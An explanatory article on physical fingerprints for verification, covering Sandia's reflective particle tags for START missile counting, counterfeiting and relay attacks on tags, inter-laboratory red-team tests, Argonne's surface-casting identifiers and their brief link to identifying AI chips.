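# Physical fingerprints that resist copying: from reflective particle tags to silicon chips

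## What a physical fingerprint is for, and how a state could defeat it

A physical fingerprint is a random detail of an object, such as the grain of a metal casing or the tiny differences between the transistors on a chip, that lets someone who has measured the object once recognise it again. Such details are very hard to reproduce. A fingerprint can be intrinsic, meaning that it arises during ordinary manufacture, or it can come from a tag applied afterwards. The best-known applied tag is the reflective particle tag, which American weapons laboratories built for counting missiles. It is a patch of clear plastic full of mineral flakes. The electronic version of a fingerprint is the physically unclonable function, or PUF, an object or circuit whose random structure gives a repeatable response that others of the same design do not give. Tolk, in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification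 of Critical Components*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, usefully defines "tag" broadly, as any pattern that identifies an item, together with whatever attaches the pattern to it.

Interest in the idea has recently spread to AI hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a PUF as one way to give each AI chip an identity, because basic serial numbers are "not adversarially robust", meaning that anyone can copy them. But the reasoning behind tags comes from arms control and begins with the difficulty of counting.

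An arms control treaty may limit how many weapons of a given type a country can have. That country, the host, keeps the weapons, and the other side's inspector sees a few of them at a time. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, imagined an inspector who finds thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at a second in June and fifty at a third in December. Because missiles move, the inspector cannot tell from these counts whether the total ever exceeded the limit. Visiting every site on the same day would settle the question, but it would take many inspectors and reveal every weapon's location to an enemy. Fetter and Garwin proposed instead to issue one tag for each weapon the treaty allows. The limit then becomes a ban on untagged weapons, and finding even one is evidence of a violation.

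### What copying does to the count

Take a treaty that allows 1,000 identical items. The host secretly has 50 more, and an inspector picks 30 of the 1,050 at random and checks them all at one moment. If the extras have no tags, the inspector needs to meet only one of them. The chance of meeting none is

(1,000/1,050) × (999/1,049) × … × (971/1,021) ≈ 0.23

so the inspection exposes the cheating about 77 per cent of the time.

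Suppose the host makes perfect copies of 50 different valid tags and puts one on each extra item. Each item now looks legal on its own, so the inspector can detect the cheating only if the sample contains both items that share a tag. For any one pair the chance of that is (30/1,050) × (29/1,049), or about 0.0008. With 50 pairs, the chance of detection is about 4 per cent, down from 77 per cent. To get back to 77 per cent, the inspector would have to check about 180 items at once. The host does need to copy many different tags, because if all 50 copies were of a single tag, it would show up at least twice in a sample of 30 about 43 per cent of the time. Timing matters too, because finding the same tag at one site in March and another in June doesn't prove copying if the item could have travelled.

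Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, ran a similar calculation for the tanks that a treaty on conventional forces in Europe would have limited. They assumed 20,000 legal tanks at 50 sites and a host that adds 10 per cent more, painted with duplicate numbers. Inspectors who visit two sites a week and check a tenth of the tanks have about a 1.4 per cent chance per inspection of finding a duplicate, and need a year to reach even odds. If the tanks carry tags that nobody can copy, one inspection at one site has a 98 per cent chance of detecting the violation.

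The same arithmetic applies to the opposite fraud, where the host removes real items and leaves dummies in their place. Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command*, applied it to an arsenal of 1,550 warheads. If inspectors authenticate 50 and find no dummy, they can be 95 per cent confident that the host has removed no more than 89.

All these figures assume that the inspector can draw from the whole stock. Extra weapons in an undeclared bunker never enter the sample, and Fetter and Garwin state that tags cannot find them. But tags can keep hidden weapons out of declared depots, which forces the host to build a second, secret system for storage, repair, testing and training. Fetter and Garwin also expected a cheating host to delay or refuse a visit before it would let anyone find an untagged missile, so in practice the evidence of cheating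 might be a refused visit.

### From a reading to a verdict

At enrolment, the inspector takes the first trusted reading of an item's fingerprint and stores it as the reference. At a later visit, the inspector reads the item again and measures how well the two readings match, for instance by counting how many bits differ or calculating how closely two images correlate. Two readings of the same object never agree perfectly, because temperature, wear and the position of the instrument change the result a little. The inspector therefore sets a threshold for how close a match must be and accepts any item that meets it. The inspector may still reject the enrolled item (false rejection) or accept a different one in its place (false acceptance). Loosening the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances.

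Some fingerprints leave a wide gap for the threshold, because readings of the same object differ far less than readings of different objects. Armknecht, Maes and colleagues cite measurements of one example in *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions*, a common type of chip memory whose cells settle into ones and zeros when the power comes on. Repeated readings of one memory differed on average in 3.57 per cent of the bits, rising to 12 per cent under large changes in the environment. Readings of two different memories of the same design differed in 49.97 per cent. The paper describes a scheme for 255-bit readings that tolerates up to 59 wrong bits. A genuine memory with a 12 per cent error rate would exceed that limit in fewer than one reading in a million. If each bit of a different memory independently has an even chance of matching, that memory would pass about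 once in 10¹⁸ tries.

A deliberate cheat can pass far more often than a random response would, though, as *Quantum-Secure Authentication with a Classical Key* (Goorden, Horstmann and colleagues, 2013) shows. The object in their experiment was a layer of zinc oxide particles that scatters light in its own random way. The verifier sends in a very faint laser pulse with a chosen shape (the challenge), and an optical device then undoes the pattern that the enrolled object should send back (the response). Only light from the genuine object comes to a point on a detector. They accepted the object if the detector registered three or more photons. The genuine object failed 9 per cent of the time, and random wrong responses passed about twice in a million. They also calculated that an attacker who knows everything about the object but does not have it would pass 6 per cent of the time by measuring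 each incoming pulse as well as physics allows and sending back the best guess.

Requiring four photons would cut the attacker's success rate to about 1 per cent but would also reject more genuine objects. Goorden and colleagues found that adding together twenty readings taken with different challenges reduces both errors to around one in a billion.

False rejections can damage a treaty as much as false acceptances. If the false rejection rate is 9 per cent per item, an inspector who reads 30 genuine items once each will raise at least one false alarm on 94 per cent of visits. To limit false alarms to one visit in a hundred, the rate must be about one in 3,000 per item. Fetter and Garwin warned that frequent false alarms help conceal real cheating, and that a host might deliberately raise the rate before moving illegal weapons. Scratching or overheating a few hundred tags could be enough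 to raise it.

The chance of a false match also depends on how many records a reading is compared with. In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, a note on biometrics, Daugman distinguishes comparing a reading with one stored record from searching a whole database. If a single comparison gives a false acceptance with probability P, a search of N records gives at least one with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. Suppose P is one in a million. An inspector who asks "is this item number 417?" makes one comparison, with a one-in-a-million risk of a false match. If the inspector asks "which of our million items is this?", an item that was never enrolled will produce a false match 63 per cent of the time. To restore the original risk, P has to fall to about one in a trillion, and the stricter threshold rejects more genuine items. This is a good reason to put an ordinary serial number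 beside the fingerprint, as Fetter and Garwin proposed, so that the inspector can check the reading against the record for that number alone. An inspector who suspects that the host enrolled one item twice, under two numbers, must still compare every record with every other, which for a million records is about 500 billion pairs.

### Ways to cheat

The attack in the worked example is counterfeiting, which means making a second object whose reading passes as that of the enrolled one. Armknecht and colleagues distinguish selective cloning, in which the attacker must match a given object, from existential cloning, in which the attacker may produce any two objects that match each other. Existential cloning is easier, and a host that makes the items or the tags can attempt it by making thousands, looking for two that happen to match, and presenting one of them for enrolment.

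In a transfer, the host moves a genuine tag or chip to another item, so it does not need to copy anything. If tags come off cleanly and the host has warning of a visit, it can tag whatever the inspector is about to see, and the 77 per cent in the example drops to zero. The tag does not have to be impossible to remove, as long as removal leaves an obvious sign. Fetter and Garwin pointed out that even a tag nobody can remove may still fail if it is on the wrong part. A host could bolt one tagged fender onto many tanks in turn and drive each past the checkpoint. The turret is a better place for the tag, because a limit on turrets is nearly a limit on tanks.

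Emulation means producing the expected reading by computation or from a recording, without the genuine object. The attacker in the zinc oxide experiment used emulation. In relaying, the host has the genuine object somewhere else, passes the inspector's query to it and sends back its answer. Because that answer is correct, it passes every test of its content. Fetter and Garwin saw little danger of relaying where the inspector can touch the tag, but a serious danger where the tag is read at a distance. Their earlier chapter suggested including coded time and location in the tag's reply.

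The host can also leave the fingerprint alone and attack the process around it. A doctored reader will accept any tag. If the host presents a dummy at enrolment, or someone alters the stored file, every later comparison is worthless, however hard the fingerprint is to copy. Fetter and Garwin thought the host's own staff might attach the tags, to save effort, but saw that the host could then hold some back for whichever weapons the inspector selects. They therefore wanted tags that record how long they have been in place. American research for START, the US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was slow to address these weaknesses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for Congress, found that up to the end of 1989 the work had concentrated on the tag and the reader, with little on how inspectors would use them as a system.

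### Who takes the reading

How many of these attacks are practical depends heavily on who does the measuring. In the simplest arrangement, the inspector carries an instrument to the item and points it at the surface. An emulator must then be a physical object that responds correctly to that instrument, so a data file alone is not enough. This is why Fetter and Garwin could say that the pattern might be public knowledge.

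A chip usually measures its own fingerprint with an internal circuit and outputs a string of bits. Armknecht and colleagues consider this an advantage for making a secret key that never leaves the chip. For catching counterfeits, they prefer that the verifier can directly observe both the fingerprint and its measurement. An inspector who receives only bits has to trust that they came from the right circuit, because any device that can send the same bits could replace it.

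Quantum physics offers a partial solution, because nobody can fully measure a pulse that contains too few photons. *Secure authentication via Quantum Physical Unclonable Functions* (2025), a review, describes protocols that don't need a trusted reader at the far end. According to the review, these protocols instead assume that nobody can build an efficient quantum emulator of the object, and it is unclear whether that assumption is plausible.

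Forden's warhead proposal shows how much equipment is needed to make a self-reported fingerprint credible. Each warhead would contain a PUF circuit that responds to inspectors' challenges, so that they could check many warheads quickly, including some on deployed missiles. Because a fake could respond under a real warhead's identity, Forden wants the treaty partners to develop and build the circuit together. A microscopic gear train would count each use and break the connections after 10,000. The partners would use half of those at manufacture to record responses for the inspectors to keep, and the limit would prevent the host from querying the circuit often enough to imitate it. A radiation detector would tie the circuit to a real warhead. Forden presents this as a concept that needs further research. The limit on queries protects only a circuit that is hard to learn, and Armknecht and colleagues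 note that for some designs a relatively small number of recorded responses was enough to predict the rest.

### What a state can bring to the task

Most anti-counterfeiting technology is used against criminals, who want a quick profit and rarely have a laboratory. Tolk asked designers of treaty tags to start with the adversary's motive and access. A state may hold the tagged item unobserved for years, and Tolk thought that for some systems an adversary could justify spending several million dollars on each tag. At $3 million each, the fifty copies in the worked example would cost $150 million, which a government might well pay for fifty extra strategic missiles. For cheaper items, the host has no reason to copy a tag if the copy would cost more than the item is worth to it.

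The host will also know how the tag works, because no military wants a foreign device on its missiles without proof that it contains no transmitter or explosive. Fetter and Garwin suggested supplying twice as many tags as needed and letting the host take half of them apart. They accepted that disclosure makes copying and spoofing easier, and proposed keeping a few subtle features secret, such as altered isotopes in one part of the tag, so that a counterfeiter could never be sure of having reproduced everything. A host with a thousand tags can also spare some for destructive study, which compromises every tag if they all hold the same secret but does much less harm if each has its own.

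For chips, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts adversaries into commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and states. Only the states have specialised semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, where staff can strip a chip's packaging, probe its wiring and rewrite circuits with a focused beam of ions. Ansari argues that this work does not scale, because editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. That is somewhat reassuring if a meaningful violation takes thousands of chips, but much less so if it takes only fifty. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) sets its security goal at stopping the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

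A state that controls the factory can tamper with chips at scale. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* includes a state that helps design and manufacture the chips in its more ambitious threat model. Ansari regards a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or fabrication as the more serious danger because it affects an entire production run. Such a backdoor is also inserted before enrolment, so the inspector's first trusted reading may be of an item that the host has already tampered with.

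Against an opponent like this, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence an inspector can find later, not that the hardware be unbreakable. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same standard to nuclear material. Tolk had reached a similar view of tags, arguing that if inspectors may remove some at random and examine them at home, the prospect will deter most adversaries, and the check in the field can be much simpler.

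## Reflective particle tags for counting missiles, from the 1980s to the 2010s

In the mid-1980s the US Department of Energy paid Sandia National Laboratories to develop a tag for the first-stage rocket motors of strategic missiles. An earlier treaty had abolished whole classes of missile, so finding any missile of those classes would prove a violation. START would let each side keep a set number of missiles, so inspectors needed a way to recognise the permitted ones. Sandia developed the reflective particle tag. According to Tolk, its designers meant it to resist copying and transfer even after a very determined adversary had held it for years.

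### Making and reading the tag

The reflectors are flakes of micaceous hematite, a crystalline iron oxide that Sandia crushed into shiny, irregular pieces. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dressel and colleagues, 1994), a contractor's report to the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, describes how an operator applies them in the field. The operator mixes the flakes into a liquid acrylic resin, daubs the mixture onto a cleaned and marked area of the missile, and partly hardens it with a portable ultraviolet lamp. The operator then adds a clear overcoat and uses the lamp again. The finished patch is about 7 cm long and 2 cm wide, with three printed marks that carry identification numbers and help the operator line up the reader.

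The resin must be thick enough to hold the flakes in place while wet and stable enough to stop them from shifting once set. To guard against transfer, it must also grip the surface so firmly that it crumbles if someone tries to peel it off. In pull tests, Hill and colleagues found that the patches tended to break apart well before they came away from the surface.

Each flake has flat facets that act as tiny mirrors. A facet reflects a lamp's light into the camera only if it faces the direction midway between the lamp and the camera. Most facets don't, so they stay dark, and the few that do show up as bright spots. Tolk compared the pictures to photographs of a starry sky. When the lamp moves, those facets go dark and others light up, so the same patch produces a different pattern. Merkle, Horak and colleagues report in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*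 that two pictures of one tag under different lamps differ as much as pictures of two different tags under the same lamp. A flat printed copy could reproduce one of these patterns, but it would show that same pattern under every lamp.

The same geometry means that the reader must be positioned precisely. Tolk put the tolerance at about one millimetre from where the inspector took the earlier reading. If the camera is 5 cm above the tag, moving it sideways by a millimetre changes its direction from each flake by about 1.1 degrees. A facet lights up only if its tilt is within a degree or two of the right direction, so a shift of a few millimetres would replace many of the bright spots with others.

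The reader that Hill and colleagues tested had twenty small lamps around a video camera. It lit them one at a time and recorded twenty images of about 250,000 pixels each. The software kept only the brightest 1 per cent of the pixels in each image, to remove the background. It then laid each new image over the stored one from the same lamp, using white squares on the printed marks to align them to within about a pixel. Finally it tried small shifts and rotations and kept the best match. The measure of a match was

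C = 100 × Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the stored and the new image. C is 100 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if no bright pixels coincide. Making one whole image brighter does not change it, which is useful when lamps vary. Tolk describes another method, which is to subtract one image from the other, pixel by pixel, and see how much light energy is left. If both images have the same total energy, the two methods rank matches in the same order, because the energy left over is proportional to 1 − C/100.

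The software took the median of the twenty values of C and compared it with a threshold. Hill and colleagues worked to a requirement that false rejections and false acceptances both be rarer than one in a million. They applied this requirement to this tag and again to the Universal videographic Reader, which later replaced the first reader. A threshold of 20.6 met the requirement for false rejections. They calculated that, at that threshold, a different tag would pass about three times in 10²² tries.

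That tiny number comes from comparisons between unrelated tags, so it describes accidental matches. A forger could meet the threshold much more easily. If all the bright pixels were equally bright, C would be the percentage of them that coincide, and a copy could pass the computer's test if about a fifth of its bright pixels were in the right place in more than half of the images. Hill and colleagues also calculated a stricter threshold of 41.2, which would require about two-fifths of the bright pixels to coincide but would reject a genuine tag once in a thousand readings.

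A forger could pass the computer's check without copying the flakes, because any object that returned roughly the right twenty patterns would satisfy the software. Tolk therefore wanted the inspector to also examine the tag under a microscope, to check that the reflectors had the right size and shape, that the bright spots came from them, and that nobody had cut or lifted the patch.

People could also compare the images by eye. Tolk found that experienced operators matched instant prints very reliably by looking for "constellations", but could not always tell when one had moved slightly, as it might in a careful counterfeit. Hill and colleagues later wrote software that alternated the old and new images on a screen so that any difference appeared to blink, the same method Clyde Tombaugh used to find Pluto in 1930. The software took about two minutes to set up, and nobody had tested it in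 the field by the time of their report.

### What Bauder's principles establish

Don Bauder, who started this work at Sandia, began from what a counterfeiter can do. Tolk reports four principles that he developed:

1. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design. Counterfeiters in Hong Kong had recently done this with the holograms on credit cards.
2. Anyone can duplicate a surface feature. There is a limit to how much detail a copy can hold, but people had demonstrated copies good enough for every magnification that is practical in the field.
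3. Anyone can duplicate a two-dimensional pattern, however complicated it is.
4. The most difficult pattern to copy is a multidimensional one produced by random processes.

Hematite flakes in resin lie at random positions and depths, and each has its own tilt and outline. To rebuild a patch, a counterfeiter would have to place thousands of reflective flakes very accurately, at the right angles.

But the last principle only ranks patterns by how hard they are to copy, which doesn't establish how hard the hardest one is or whether a government could copy it. Tolk relies instead on the observation that no one had demonstrated a "practical process for copying a properly designed tag". That makes it easy to call the tag secure, and in the summary Tolk rates its security as the highest of any tag then available. The rating is well supported as a comparison with holograms and printed labels, but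 whether it holds against a state with ten or twenty years to work on a tag depends on three things that the observation leaves open.

The strength of Tolk's claim depends partly on how hard anyone had tried, since a process that nobody has demonstrated may be impossible or may just need a few million dollars that nobody has yet spent. The phrase "properly designed" also weakens the claim, because a version of the tag had already failed by the time Tolk wrote, and a defender can always say afterwards that a defeated design was not a proper one. Tolk was also writing in 1992, and tools for placing small objects improve. In a later Sandia report, *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014), including Tolk, warn that a single technical advance by an adversary could make inspection equipment of this kind obsolete. A tag that has to last as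 long as a treaty must resist the tools available when the treaty ends, not just those available when the inspector applied it.

### Rival laboratories as testers

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, defeated the first version of the tag in 1988 or 1989, according to *US START TID Development Program*, a set of slides by Fuller (2006). Livermore did this "on the sly" for the military's Joint Staff. Fuller, by 2006 a consultant, had managed the programme at the Department of Energy from 1990 to 1992. Fuller does not say whether Livermore copied a pattern, moved a tag intact or found some other weakness, and notes that much of the work was secret, especially the methods of defeat and the successes. In 1989 the US government was also demonstrating the tag to the Soviet delegation.

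In Fuller's view, the urgency and embarrassment that followed probably made money plentiful. The government spent about $30 million over six years. Seven Department of Energy laboratories joined an advisory group, which chose one laboratory to develop each idea and another to attack it. Livermore attacked Sandia's improved tag, Argonne an ultrasonic tag from Pacific Northwest Laboratory, and Los Alamos Argonne's method of taking plastic casts of a surface.

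The laboratories assumed that the opponent had great skill and an unlimited budget, and that no inspector was permanently present. They also assumed that the opponent knew everything about the technology, and allowed themselves no hidden features. This was stricter than the approach of Fetter and Garwin, who wanted to keep a few details of each tag secret. But the laboratories assumed that inspectors could protect the tag reader, so their results do not cover a host that tampers with it.

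This arrangement produced better evidence than an inventor's assurance. Livermore had the skills of a state laboratory and later developed a competing seal, and its first attack succeeded against a tag that was already headed for the negotiations. The later results are harder to interpret. Fuller says that the expanded programme began with few formal criteria, and that the laboratories judged resistance to tampering subjectively at first and put informal numbers on it later. The improved particle tag and the ultrasonic tag survived, but without knowing how long the attackers worked or what they tried, an outsider cannot tell how hard it would have been for the Soviet Union to defeat them.

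Hill and colleagues do give one result in public. Their company had designed a cheap loop seal whose ends sat in a clear block filled with reflective particles. Idaho National Engineering Laboratory tried to open the loop without leaving traces, and inspectors found evidence of every attempt in less than five minutes. That result is encouraging about tampering, but the test didn't cover whether someone could copy the particles.

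Fuller concluded that the most secure approaches were active electronics and features buried inside an item or running through all of it, rather than a patch on its surface.

Sandia's tag also had to work when ordinary inspectors used it. In November 1990 Hill and colleagues ran a week of trials in Albuquerque in which operational staff made tags and read them on a workbench, in sunlight, indoors, in darkness and in the cold. The predicted rate of false acceptances was only two in 100 million, but false rejections were too common, especially in extreme cold. Direct sunlight degraded the images, and scores fell when staff used different equipment for the reference reading and the later one. At about −29°C the batteries ran flat before the reader had warmed up. In separate tests, salt fog and fungus corroded aluminium and steel around the tags and cut the scores by more than 15 points, though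 tags on composite materials held up well.

Sandia then produced a second design, RPT-2, with a new blend of resins. It was simpler to apply, hardened faster, gave brighter reflections and was harder to tamper with. A second trial, in April 1992, confirmed that it was better than the original. The United States and the Soviet Union had already signed START on 31 July 1991, and the treaty did not include the tag.

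### The treaty chooses a production number

The treaty that emerged required identifiers only on intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers. The US Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the inspection protocol, defines the identifier as a non-repeating production number, or a copy of it. The inspected country applies it "using its own technology". Inspectors have the right to read it from a place their escort specifies. If the number is out of sight, the inspected country must duplicate it on a visible part of the surface.

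According to the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators had an ordinary factory serial number in mind. For existing missiles that travelled in sealed launch canisters, the number went on the canister alone, so an inspector who read it identified the canister, not the missile. Soviet negotiators had said that they were not certain of the numbers on the rocket stages inside, and that opening the canisters to check was an unacceptable burden. Missiles built after the treaty was signed carried numbers on both the canister and the first stage, and the host had to declare which canister number went with which stage number.

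By Bauder's principles, a serial number offers no protection against copying. Anyone with paint can duplicate it, and the annex specifies when the host should do so. The number alone would not prevent the duplicate-tag fraud in the earlier worked example, so START relied on other measures. Each side had to supply the numbers of new missiles within five days of production, and monitors at the gates of certain factories learned each number before the missile left. A secret missile would have to come from somewhere other than a monitored factory and never be seen at the same time as the missile whose number it copied. The numbers let inspectors check the missiles they found against the records, but a matching number could not prove that a missile was the one recorded.

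Fuller, who was "unaware of ultimate interagency strategy", did not know why the government gave up the stronger tags. He suggested that one or both countries may have found the technologies too complicated or too intrusive, or that the American government may have acted out of political expediency.

Some of what Hill and colleagues recorded fits the idea that intrusiveness mattered. In 1990 the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured a fibre-optic seal from Livermore because it seemed less intrusive than a patch stuck to a missile, although the seal needed much more development. But when Hill's company and an officer from the Defense Nuclear Agency ranked 25 criteria for choosing a tag, they put uniqueness first, resistance to counterfeiting second, being non-intrusive eleventh and low cost last. The people designing the tags and the people who had to accept them on missiles may have wanted different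 things. This evidence does not settle how much intrusiveness mattered, since a tag can be rejected for several reasons at once.

The two accounts also disagree about how close the tags came to use. Fuller recalls that a Pentagon working group accepted both surviving technologies in 1991 and 1992, and that the military readied them for deployment and began training inspectors. According to Hill and colleagues, the Pentagon's acquisition office ordered an end to development of the particle tag's reading system on 18 April 1991, three months before the treaty was signed, and the ultrasonic tag never went beyond a laboratory prototype. They estimated that the particle system still needed about six months of work before anyone could start buying it. Ten working sets of its equipment existed, and Fuller may have had these in mind. The contractor's report deserves more weight on dates and the state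 of the hardware, because Hill and colleagues did the work and wrote it up at the time, while Fuller was recalling events more than a decade later.

### Automatic and handheld readers

Sandia returned to the tag after cameras and computers had improved. In 2010 Merkle and colleagues described a reader that ran from a laptop, switched its own lamps, read the tag's label and looked up the stored images. They used only two lighting angles for simplicity, but said a field version would use more to make copying harder.

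They tested the system 1,543 times on three tags, removing and replacing the camera between readings. It completed 86 per cent of the trials and correctly validated the tag in all of them. The other 14 per cent failed because of the software, which could not read the label in nearly three-quarters of these cases and failed to capture an image in most of the rest. No failures came from a misaligned camera, which had been a concern because of the one-millimetre tolerance.

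These are good results for reliability, but they do not reach the standard of the START years. With no false rejections in about 1,330 completed trials, the true rate could still be as high as one in 440, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million by the same method would take about three million trials without a failure, and many more than three tags. The trials also did not test resistance to copying, because every tag that the operators presented was genuine. A reader that accepted anything with a readable label would also have made no false rejections.

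Merkle and colleagues were considering a two-part epoxy that would set in about five minutes without an ultraviolet lamp. The old resin had been through extensive security evaluation, they wrote, and a new one would need its own study of mechanical, environmental and security properties. Livermore's findings on the earlier tag therefore apply to a particular recipe. Merkle and colleagues were also still working on software to distinguish an accidental scratch from a cut made by someone trying to remove the tag, which matters if a host can damage tags on purpose and blame ordinary wear.

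All these readers had to touch the tag or a frame around it, which some facility owners do not allow. Smartt and colleagues built a handheld reader that works from about 10 cm away. Because a handheld camera moves, the software compares the live picture with the stored one 25 times a second and shows the operator crosshairs and a bubble like a spirit level's. When the alignment is good enough, the camera takes about 100 pictures in a little over a second while three lamps flash in turn. The software keeps the sharpest and looks for small distinctive features that appear in both the stored and new images.

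When Smartt and colleagues read the same tag twice, between 8 and 36 per cent of the features matched. Fewer than 1 per cent matched when they used the wrong lamp, and practically none when they used a different tag. They set the pass mark at 5 per cent, which they call arbitrary. The test they describe as the case of a counterfeit tag used a second genuine tag with its own random pattern, so it shows only that the reader can tell two unrelated tags apart. A real counterfeit would resemble the original, and it might not have to resemble it very closely to reach 5 per cent. They could not have raised the pass mark much, because one genuine reading scored only 7.9 per cent.

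Reading a tag from a distance also changes how accurate a copy must be. The contact reader registers a facet only if its tilt is within about 1.7 degrees of the ideal, while the handheld one accepts about 6 degrees, so a forger could set each facet's tilt about three and a half times less accurately. But the wider tolerance also brings about twelve times as many flakes into each picture, since the number grows with the square of the angle, and the handheld reader's sharper camera locates each flake to within 3.4 micrometres instead of 6.7. Smartt and colleagues combined these effects into a rough score for confidence that a tag's image is unique, and the handheld reader scored three times better than the contact reader. They acknowledge that no formalism can give an absolute value for security, because part of it depends on how difficult an adversary would find it to replicate an existing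 tag.

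## Fingerprints already in the item: surface texture and internal grain, 1989 to 2025

A resin patch identifies a missile only while it stays attached, and the host has to let someone glue it on. While Sandia worked on the particle tag, two other American laboratories looked for random detail that the missile already had. Such an intrinsic fingerprint has no glued joint to open, so a cheat can move it only by moving part of the item too. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, studied the microscopic relief of metal surfaces. Pacific Northwest Laboratory, in Washington State, photographed surfaces through a microscope and used ultrasound to record the material underneath.

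### Casts of a metal surface

Argonne chose the scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons over a specimen and builds a picture from the electrons that come off it. Argonne's engineers first considered attaching the microscope to the missile. They built a trial version that could resolve one micrometre and designed a 52-kilogram model for field use, but decided it was more practical to bring a cast of the surface to the microscope.

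*Plastic-Casting Intrinsic-Surface Unique Identifier*, a 1995 report by Palm and De Volpi, describes the method. The inspector rubs about a square centimetre of the surface with sandpaper to add fine scratches, dips a strip of cellulose acetate tape in acetone, and lays the softened strip over the scratches. Surface tension draws the dissolved plastic into them, where it hardens. The inspector throws away the first cast, because it pulls off grit and loose metal, and takes a later one home. A bar-code label then protects the spot.

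In the laboratory, technicians coat the cast with a very thin layer of gold, which drains away electric charge, and photograph small parts of it at about 5,000 times magnification. Each pixel covers about 0.03 micrometres. A computer aligns the new image with the stored one and calculates their correlation. No electronic equipment has to come near the missile, which eases a host's worries about safety and spying.

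A cast of a surface can also be used as a mould to copy it, so Palm and De Volpi tried this. They scratched a disc of gold-palladium alloy, took a plastic cast of it, coated the cast with up to a micrometre of gold vapour, and dissolved the plastic. This left a gold foil with the same relief as the disc. In one example, two casts of the original had a correlation of 0.919, and the original and a copy had a correlation of 0.875, so correlation alone was barely enough to distinguish the copy from the original.

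The copies were least accurate along the highest ridges, which show up brightest under the microscope. Palm and De Volpi therefore added a test that measures how often the brightest 15 per cent of pixels in one image disagree with those in the other. On a scale from 0 to 2.7, the two genuine casts scored 0.547 and the original and its copy scored 0.900. They proposed accepting a small area if its correlation was above 0.7 and its disagreement below 0.6. One of the seven comparisons with a copy still passed.

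An inspector could make up for this by checking many areas. Palm and De Volpi suggested examining 144 and requiring 80 per cent to pass. If each copied area has a one-in-seven chance of passing, a forged surface would pass in about 21 areas when it needs about 115. A forger who doesn't know which areas the inspector has on record must also copy all the roughly six million that fit in a square centimetre. But Palm and De Volpi fitted their limits to the same few images they then reported, and nobody had yet tried the 144-area rule. They also set the limits using genuine casts at 4,000 times magnification and copies at 5,500, so the magnification may explain some of the difference.

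They had a theoretical reason to expect copies to fail. Suppose that each casting step preserves a fraction m of the contrast in detail of a certain fineness. The inspector's cast of the genuine surface keeps m. A forger makes a mould and then a copy from it, and the inspector casts the copy, so only m³ is left after the three steps. The gap between m and m³ is widest when m = 1/√3, or about 0.58, where a genuine cast keeps 58 per cent of the contrast and a cast of the copy keeps 19 per cent. Coarser detail survives all three steps, while the finest detail is missing even from a genuine cast. At 700 times magnification, which shows only the coarser detail, Palm and De Volpi could not tell their copies from the original.

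This calculation assumes that the forger's steps lose as much as the inspector's. A forger with a better process would narrow the gap, and Palm and De Volpi found that gold vapour gave more faithful copies than a liquid did. The calculation doesn't apply to a forger who carves the pattern directly, but that would require a tool accurate to about 0.03 micrometres across a square centimetre.

Argonne's results are consistent with Bauder's principle about copying surfaces, because the lab's method had some success only after the inspector took the reading from the field and examined it under an electron microscope.

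### An unfinished test, and the weather

Los Alamos's job was to attack Argonne's method. It prepared copies in 1991 and again by 1993, but according to Palm and De Volpi it never gave Argonne the surfaces to inspect. In 1993 it sent casts that its own staff had made, without saying which was the reference. Argonne began to examine them but did not finish. The copies were epoxy and the originals were aluminium, so an inspector would have noticed the difference at once. Palm and De Volpi wanted Los Alamos to show that it could make a metal copy and blend it invisibly into a larger metal surface. They were defending their own invention, but their account establishes that the two laboratories never completed a realistic trial.

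Los Alamos also questioned whether the genuine surface would keep its fingerprint. It found that the correlation fell as more casts were taken from the same surface, and calculated that it would level off at about 0.74, not far above Argonne's limit of 0.7. Palm and De Volpi blamed this on the way Los Alamos pressed the tape onto the metal. Los Alamos also warned that corrosion would attack the sharp edges left by the sandpaper, the features that the microscope records, and tested this by fixing samples to the outside of a building. Palm and De Volpi dismissed the results because the samples had been covered by a plastic bag instead of a close-fitting label, but they still listed sensitivity to corrosion and weathering among the method's disadvantages. Fuller recalled "environmental robustness issues" with all the surface tags of the START years.

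The method was also slow. With the existing equipment, two people working full time could check about two casts a week, so fifty missiles would take almost six months. Palm and De Volpi designed an automated system that they expected to handle thirty casts a week. Even then, the result would come a few days after the inspection, and if the inspectors returned, the host would have had time to bring in the legal missile.

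Pacific Northwest's surface method, microvideography, was much simpler. The inspector filmed a printed label or a patch of the item through a microscope and compared the picture with an earlier one by eye. Hill and colleagues saw a demonstration and studied some pictures of bar codes, but the laboratory did not let them use the equipment. They thought the method might suit stock-taking. Some differences between labels were very subtle, so they recommended replacing the inspector's judgement with an objective comparison.

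### Paper and packaging

Goods kept indoors are exposed to less weather, and their makers usually want to stop criminals, not states. In 2005 a team at Imperial College London proposed using surface fingerprints to protect such goods. Buchanan and colleagues (2005), in *Forgery*, found that almost all the paper documents, plastic cards and packaging they examined had a unique pattern of microscopic imperfections, which they called "virtually impossible to modify controllably". According to Scientific American, they moved a focused laser over the surface and measured the light scattered at four angles. The scanner was cheap, portable and fast. Science News' *Roughing up counterfeiters* reported that the fingerprints remained readable after the researchers had crumpled, soaked, baked or scrubbed the paper.

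Later researchers did without the laser. A flatbed scanner can scan the same patch of paper in four orientations, and a phone can photograph it from several positions. Software uses the changes in brightness to map which way each tiny part of the surface tilts, and this map is the fingerprint.

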